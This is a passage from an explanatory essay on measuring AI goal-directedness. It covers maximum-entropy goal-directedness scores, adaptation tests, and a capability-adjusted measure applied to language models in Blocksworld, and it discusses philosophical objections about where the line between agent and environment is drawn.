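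Two further experiments establish why the switching rule changes. In one, the experimenter removes any effect that comfort has on other variables. If the rule still changes, the system values comfort for its own sake. In the other, the experimenter disconnects the heater so that it affects nothing. The rule should then stop changing, since no rule could improve comfort. If the system passes all three tests, the heater's state counts as a decision and comfort as the utility it serves.

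Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on ice. It can go left or right, and it slips to the other side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the cheese is later on the left 90% of the time and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should start going left. The MEG score doesn't depend on whether it does. A mouse that always goes right gets the maximum score for cheese, 0.693, both before the change and after it, when it gets the cheese only 30% of the time. A mouse that learns to go left also scores 0.693.

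A thermostat on the wall fails the adaptation test. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they hold that a trained reinforcement learning policy with fixed weights generally fails the test, while the training process passes because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents comes from the process that creates them.

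This draws the line in time as well as in space. Game theorists distinguish changes made before the players choose their policies from changes made afterwards, because the policies can take only the earlier changes into account. If the rewiring comes after the sale, comfort is 10% and the signed score is −0.368. If the designers know about it in advance, they reverse the rule, comfort is 90% and the score is 0.368. By the criterion proposed above, this difference reflects a fact about the system, because anyone can check whether the designers knew.

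The adaptation test also depends on the choice of variables. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's reading is correct or not. If the graph includes all three variables, the test identifies the blueprint as the decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the test identifies the thermometer instead. MacDermott and colleagues add that the test depends on which variables someone has labelled as mechanisms, and that it gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas MEG measures the degree of goal-directedness.

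Systems can adapt to different degrees. In an online post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and how many kinds of change it can handle. The 30-day table above varies only the speed. They also note that a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat.

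Agents built from language models can adapt without any change to their weights, because what they observe enters their context and affects their next action. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests this with agents that work in a command-line terminal. The researchers change the conditions of a familiar task without telling the agent, which has to discover the change, revise its strategy and still complete the task. The drop in performance from the original task to the altered one measures how well the model adapts. Training on altered environments improved results on altered tasks that the models had not trained on, and so did training models to reason about the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or verifying.

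*Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) distinguishes two ways agents can fail in unfamiliar environments: getting the local format wrong and misunderstanding what their actions do. The rewired heater is an example of the second. Letting agents explore first and build a description of how the environment responds was critical in complex settings where their earlier knowledge failed. An analyst who counted that description as part of the environment and scored only the fixed model would leave out the part that adapts.

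### Why MEG has no score under intervention

MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations a system normally meets. MacDermott and colleagues call this the main drawback of their measure compared with the adaptation test. In their example, two policies that act differently only in the starting state may spend their time in different parts of the environment and so get very different scores.

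"Measuring Goal-Directedness" suggests that scores under intervention might separate a system's true goals from spurious ones, which predict its behaviour only because they normally coincide with the true ones. Suppose a lamp always stands beside the cheese and a mouse always goes to the lamp. The mouse scores 0.693 both for the goal of reaching the cheese and for the goal of reaching the lamp. If an experimenter puts the lamp on a randomly chosen side, the mouse finds the cheese half the time. Its score for cheese drops to 0, while its score for the lamp stays at 0.693.

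Randomising the relation between two possible goals is a safer test than reversing it. If the experimenter always put the lamp on the side opposite the cheese, the mouse would never find the cheese, but its unsigned score for cheese would again be 0.693.

MacDermott and colleagues say that running MEG on a system's behaviour under interventions "may fix" the problem, but they leave defining such a score to future work. One difficulty is that an analyst can't calculate how the system will behave under an intervention from how it behaves without one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how far an agent's behaviour in one environment determines what it will do in another. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the observed environment and chooses what it expects to be best.

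Even then, we may not be able to predict its next choice. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. Two models of the disease agree on these figures and on how blood pressure and recovery are correlated under each treatment. Suppose the AI then treats patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. In one model, treatment B works for 80% of these patients and treatment A for 20%. In the other, treatment A works for 80% and treatment B for 40%. The AI would treat ordinary patients the same way whichever model it believed, so we can't tell from its record which treatment it would choose for the patients taking the second drug.

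For ordinary patients, an AI that always chooses treatment B gets the maximum score of 0.693 for curing the disease, whichever model it believes. The score therefore doesn't show what the AI will do for patients who take the second drug.

Bellot and colleagues also derive an exact condition for when past behaviour does rule out a decision in the new environment. Roughly, this is more likely when the intervention creates a situation that was already common in the old environment. If most patients already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces, their results would be much more informative about the new patients. Otherwise, someone has to carry out the intervention and observe what the system does.

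### Adjusting for capability

Neither MEG nor the adaptation test separates a system that can't do better from one that isn't trying. Arghal and colleagues name this as a general weakness of judging goals from behaviour, since a system may fail consistently because it lacks ability and not because it lacks the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* deals with the problem directly by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities:

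$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here *R* is the total reward, π is the model's actual policy, and "best" is the best policy available to a model with the same relevant capabilities. A value of 1 means the model makes full use of what it can do, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it does worse than chance. A value above 1 shows that the researchers have underestimated the model's capabilities.

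This measure scores the rewired thermostat much as signed MEG does. If the relevant capability is telling a cold room from a hot one 90% of the time, the best achievable comfort is 90% and the thermostat's value is (0.1 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = −1.

The best achievable reward is the difficult quantity to measure. The researchers estimated it by dividing tasks into smaller ones and testing each model on those separately. They worked in Blocksworld, a simulated world in which a model stacks blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging more readings gives a better estimate.

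In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. The researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this size to the true heights and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully as it did when measuring was its only task. Suppose that towers of two random blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17.5, and the model's real towers 17. The model's value is then (17 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.8.

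Three other tasks followed the same method. In one, the model knew the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that the environment replaced its action with a random one and a 20% chance that a distracting Wikipedia passage appeared. The last combined all the earlier tasks, so the model had to measure, plan and build.

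The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their capabilities, even though no task had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. The shortfall was clearest when the models had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro continued after measuring each block only once, although its output stated that it should probably take several readings.

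The greater length of the text in the larger tasks does not alone explain why the models did worse on them. The researchers led the Gemini models through all the smaller tasks in a single long conversation, and the models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same work themselves.

The values also differed from plain performance. No model was perfect at planning and building the towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had values near 1 because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, yet they did no better than the others in the larger task, so their values were lower. The models ranked similarly across all four tasks, and in roughly the same order in a further test that recorded whether a model would rebuild a tower after it fell.

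This method assumes that a model puts more effort into a small task than into a large one. If it were equally careless in both, the researchers would mistake the carelessness for a lack of ability and give the model a score of 1. The score also depends on how they divide the task, because another division might reveal an ability that the model isn't using.

### The retry loop again

The experiments did not include models with scaffolds, but the definition is easy to apply to the retry example. The model is right 60% of the time on each try. If this is the best it can do, its actual and best success rates for one call are both 60%, so its value is 1. With three tries, both rates are 93.6%, so its value is again 1, whatever the random baseline. MEG gives 0.274, 0.330 and 1.078 for the same three descriptions.

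That stability depends on the model doing its best. The table adds three other models to the comparison.

| Model | One call | Three calls, loop in the environment | Loop absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can reach 60% per try and does | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can reach 60% but settles for 50% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Can reach 60% but guesses at random | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Can only guess at random | Undefined | Undefined | 1 |

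The model that settles for 50% scores higher with the loop absorbed because extra tries make up for some of its missing effort. Its success rate after three tries is 87.5%, not far below the 93.6% it could have reached. Absorbing the loop also lowers the baseline from 57.8% to 25%, which raises the score further. A model that doesn't try at all scores 0.48 with the loop absorbed, and all of that score comes from the scaffold's tests and retries.

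The program that can only guess can do no better than random choice with one call, so the formula divides zero by zero. The same happens with three calls if the loop is in the environment. If the loop counts as part of the agent, the combined system succeeds 57.8% of the time. This is the best it can do and better than a single random guess, so its score is 1, the same as for the model that uses its full ability.

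A value of 1 also doesn't show how much the system can do or which component does it. A model that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 30% of the time both get 1 if that is the best each can do. Adding the loop doesn't change the 60% model's value, because the loop raises the actual result and the best achievable one together. The MEG scores, or the success rates with and without the loop, show more about what the loop contributes.

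A value above 1 shows that the analyst has drawn the line between agent and environment inconsistently. For example, if the analyst tests the model's ability with a single call but records its performance with the loop, the value is (0.936 − 0.25)/(0.6 − 0.25) = 1.96. A system can't perform better than its maximum ability, so the capability test must have left out a part of the system that the performance test included.

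## Whether a score that depends on the line can be objective

If a MEG score depends on where the line between agent and environment is, there may be no fact about how goal-directed a system is. Two papers from 2025 raise this doubt. Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference, which they describe as a set of arbitrary commitments. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss MEG directly and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

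### Four conditions of agency

Abel and colleagues begin with a common philosophical definition, under which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice.

The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of how the boundary can move. A person feeling their way with a stick may treat the stick as part of the body or as a separate object. In a learning program with a neural network, the boundary could include the random number generator and every layer of the network, or only the last few layers.

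They illustrate the source of action by comparing a bird flapping its wings, which seems to act, with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball, which doesn't. But a causal test of this difference depends on which variables the model includes. The thermometer, for example, counted as the decision only when the modeller left out its blueprint.

Any behaviour is consistent with some goal. A rock's behaviour fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. An observer therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Whether a system adapts similarly depends on what counts as adaptation. A fixed rule adapts if giving different outputs for different inputs is enough, but not if the rule itself must change.

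An analyst using MEG makes the first three choices explicitly. The decision variables and their inputs set the boundary, the causal graph specifies what acts on what, and the maximum-entropy predictions and random baseline determine what counts as evidence of a goal. A reward of zero everywhere then scores 0, because it predicts only random choice. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) similarly notes that describing something as an agent with a constant utility yields no false predictions but no informative ones either. MEG doesn't require the fourth choice, since a mouse can get the maximum score whether or not it would adapt to a change.

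### From several lines to an arbitrary one

Abel and colleagues show that more than one boundary is often plausible, and they call the choice between them arbitrary. If "arbitrary" means that no choice is better than another, this doesn't follow from there being several plausible boundaries.

Some of the lines in the worked cases were wrong. Leaving the memory out of the recall task implied that a perfect policy would succeed half the time, but it always succeeded. Hiding the question from a model that could read it raised the score of its answers from 0.274 to 1.386.

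Other choices of line changed what the score measured. With the thermostat's sensor exposed, the score measures how well the device uses its readings, and with the sensor absorbed, it measures how well the heater suits the room. Someone who wants to measure one of these has a reason to prefer the corresponding line.

Some choices are arbitrary. Nothing about the calculator determines whether the list of possible answers should have 100 entries or 1,000, yet the longer list raises the absorbed score from 4.177 to 6.364. The same is true of whether to count every copy of a stored bit as a decision.

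On a weaker reading, a choice is arbitrary if the system alone doesn't determine it. Abel and colleagues are right that the choice is arbitrary in this sense in every case here, and frame-dependence requires nothing stronger. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work.

They also leave open how to choose a frame. One possibility they mention is to turn Dennett's view into a rule and pick the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. MEG would be a poor guide for such a rule, because picking the line with the highest score would mean counting the temperature as part of the agent even in a room that stays comfortable by itself, and always preferring the longer list of answers. A better rule would compare predictions based on the goal with the best prediction available without it, instead of with chance.

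### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG with variations on the mouse example. In the first, the grid has no cheese. Every strategy is then optimal, so they say wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. They conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the MEG score is 0 when the decisions can't affect the utility, so MEG doesn't count every optimal policy as goal-directed. A mouse that always goes left in the empty grid is perfectly predictable, but assuming that its goal is cheese still gives each move probability ½, so the score is ln ½ − ln ½ = 0.

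Rajcic and Søgaard note that all behaviours tie in the empty grid. The tie doesn't support their claim, because every behaviour scores 0, and a score of 0 means that the behaviour is no evidence for the goal. The tie would matter more if an analyst divided each score by that of a perfect policy, because the result would be 0/0, which is undefined.

The second example replaces the mouse with a stone that "craves" cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard think the same proof may already deal with it. That depends on which options the analyst lists for the stone. If the only option is to stay put, the ceiling is ln 1 = 0 and so is the score. But if the options are "left", "right" and "stay", with the cheese on one side, random choice would find the cheese a third of the time and the stone never does. The short form then gives ln(1/(2/3)) = 0.405, and the stone appears to be avoiding the cheese.

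The mistake is to list moves that a stone can't make. The same list would be correct for a mouse that could move but always stayed put, which would also score 0.405. Anyone can check whether an object can move.

In the third example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the verdict depends on how one models the case, because the two moves could lead to different states with the same utility. But the score for the goal of reaching the hole is 0 either way, because every policy has the same expected utility. This holds even if the graph has an arrow from the move to the outcome, in which case the proof about influence may not apply. If the analyst also allows the side of entry as a target, a mouse that always enters from the left scores 0.693, but for a different goal.

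This example becomes more troublesome if the hole always catches a mouse that goes left but catches only 99.9% of those that go right. Going left is then the only optimal policy, so a mouse that always goes left scores 0.693 for reaching the hole. As with the thermostat that barely controls its room, the score jumps as soon as the agent has any influence on the outcome.

### Two mice

The fourth example adds a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they decide simultaneously. Rajcic and Søgaard draw a graph in which each decision affects the other. MEG can't score this graph because causal Bayesian networks don't allow loops.

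However, a mouse can't respond to a move that another mouse is making at the same moment. If the moves are simultaneous, there is no arrow between them, and if one mouse goes first, there is only one arrow, so the graph has no loop in either case.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that each mouse's best strategy may depend on the other's, and that the work of solving such games grows exponentially. MEG doesn't require solving the game, because the analyst scores one mouse by treating the other's actual behaviour as part of the environment. Suppose the two mice compete for the cheese, a coin toss decides who gets it if both arrive, and the second mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. For the first mouse, going towards the cheese has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and going away has an expected utility of 0. If the first mouse always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.693,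 the same as when it is alone.

This calculation assumes that the second mouse would keep its habits if the first changed its own, but competitors often adapt to each other. Suppose the first mouse gets food only by choosing the side that the second doesn't, and the second wants to catch it. Any habit would let the second mouse predict the first's choice, so the first mouse's safest strategy is to toss a coin, and the second's best reply is to do the same. The first mouse then scores 0, the same as a mouse that wanders at random with no interest in food, so MEG can't detect a goal that an agent pursues by being unpredictable.

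### Cheese or cheddar

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how to distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. If every piece of cheese is cheddar, MEG can't distinguish the goal of reaching cheese from the goal of reaching cheddar, just as it couldn't distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the lamp that always stood beside it.

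An experimenter can separate them by using mozzarella in half the runs, if the mouse can tell which cheese is there:

| Mouse | Score for cheese | Score for cheddar |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to either cheese | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| Always goes to cheddar, moves at random for mozzarella | 0.131 | 0.347 |

The cheddar score is the same for both mice because only their behaviour in the cheddar runs can affect it. Comparing the columns shows which goal fits each mouse better. This comparison works only for distinctions that someone has thought of and can vary, and the possible distinctions are endless. The objection therefore limits what an analyst can learn from a given set of runs, but it doesn't make the scores a matter of opinion.

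### A fit between a model and a system

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. Part of their argument is that Dennett's approach allows several equally valid interpretations of the same behaviour. They think anyone who adopts it has to give up objective measurement.

Dennett rejected this inference in 1981. He held that we can choose whether to treat something as having beliefs and desires, but how well doing so predicts its behaviour is a "perfectly objective" fact. He imagined Martians who could predict the stock market by tracking every particle. They would still miss a real pattern unless they saw that countless different finger movements and sounds are all ways of ordering the same 500 shares. He also accepted that two interpretations might work equally well, and held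 that this too would be a fact.

MEG fits this reply because two analysts who use the same causal model and the same goal will calculate the same score, however much they know about the mechanism. Both compare the goal with random choice, so an engineer who understands every part of the thermostat still gets 0.693 with the sensor exposed.

However, a high score doesn't show that a system really has intentions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to AI systems is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining them, this is at least good evidence that they really are intentional agents. The alternative explanation considered there is a description of the system's low-level algorithms. A high score requires only that treating the system as goal-directed predicts its behavior better than chance, which is a much easier test. A comfortable room passed it when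 the wide line was used.

The practical disagreement between the two papers is smaller than Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues likewise describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to observe how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with many agents, but anyone who builds a simulation also has to decide what belongs to each agent and what belongs to its surroundings.

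Arghal and colleagues respond to the objections by also examining the internal activity of the language model that navigated grids. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from this activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Evaluators can therefore judge a move against the model's apparent map as well as the real grid. Scoring the moves with the recovered map as the input would resemble exposing a sensor, because errors in the map would no longer count as bad choices.

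Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals, because different networks may pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is compatible with the result of Arghal and colleagues, who read the activity of a single network and looked for positions and plans instead of a general signature of a goal.

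### The comparison with velocity

A defender of MEG can accept that its scores are relative and still call them objective. Velocity is also relative, but it isn't a matter of opinion. If a passenger walks towards the back of a train at 1 metre per second while the train moves forward at 30, the passenger's speed is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 29 relative to the ground.

Recent work on agency takes a similar position. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to stated choices about what counts as outside it, what counts as an object, and how far ahead to look. It treats these choices as part of the system's description and compares systems only when the choices match. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) includes the boundary, the scale of observation and the time horizon in the experimental specification.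 For MEG, matching choices would mean using the same options, inputs, targets and random baseline.

Even a reversed ranking is no objection to this view. A seated passenger is slower than the walking one relative to the train, but faster relative to the ground. The third and fourth thermostats in this table also change places:

| Sensor accuracy | How often the heater follows the reading | Score with sensor exposed | Score with sensor absorbed |
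|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Always | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% | Always | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| 75% | Always | 0.693 | 0.131 |
| 100% | 90% of the time | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The comparison does not extend to conversion. Adding the train's speed converts any passenger's speed along the track from the train's frame to the ground's, but no such rule converts MEG scores when the line moves. The first three thermostats have the same exposed score but different absorbed scores, so the absorbed score can't be calculated from the exposed score. The reverse is also impossible, because the second and fourth thermostats have the same absorbed score but different exposed scores.

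Anyone with the complete causal model can calculate the score for any line, so the scores never contradict each other. But one score alone is not enough to calculate the others. In this example, the missing information is the sensor's accuracy, which is a fact about the system and not about the two descriptions.

In special cases, a score for one line can be converted into a score for another. An input that adds nothing to the others can be inside or outside the line without affecting the score. Promoting a variable that has no effect on the utility also leaves the score unchanged and adds a known amount to the ceiling. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about distant goals gives only a bound, which is that the score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as the score for the more distant one.

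Velocity also differs from MEG in that all frames moving at a steady speed are equally valid, whereas a causal graph used to compute MEG is wrong if it omits a needed input.

### Testing whether two descriptions agree

No general rule exists for converting scores, but one can check whether a coarse description of a system is faithful to a detailed one. Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction, which requires a translation from the detailed model's variables and interventions to those of the coarse model. One can then intervene in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it in the coarse model. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if both routes always give the same probabilities.

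Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to the actor-critic system, which Kenton and colleagues had suggested, without justification, treating as one agent. They prove that the one-agent model is a valid abstraction of the two-agent model, and that its single agent maximises the true reward, although neither the actor nor the critic does so alone.

Two valid descriptions of a system can agree about cause and effect but have different MEG scores. Absorbing the thermostat's sensor gives a smaller graph that correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the room's temperature or the heater, but it lowers the score from 0.693 to 0.368.

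The same framework can rule out some collective agents. Roughly, if none of the parts would change its rule in response to changes elsewhere, and the coarse model keeps every distinction among the inputs, the whole can't be an agent that adapts its rule. Counting a thermostat and its sensor as one system therefore doesn't make them adaptive, even though the pair has a positive MEG score.

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested lines drawn around whole countries. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens in five countries voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original levels.

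| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the effect of their vote on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as an agent worked well under the first two decision-making methods and failed under the third. Some of that failure may come from the difficulty of learning the translation with a neural network. But the line between agent and environment was in the same place each time, so the large difference in results came from how the countries made their decisions.
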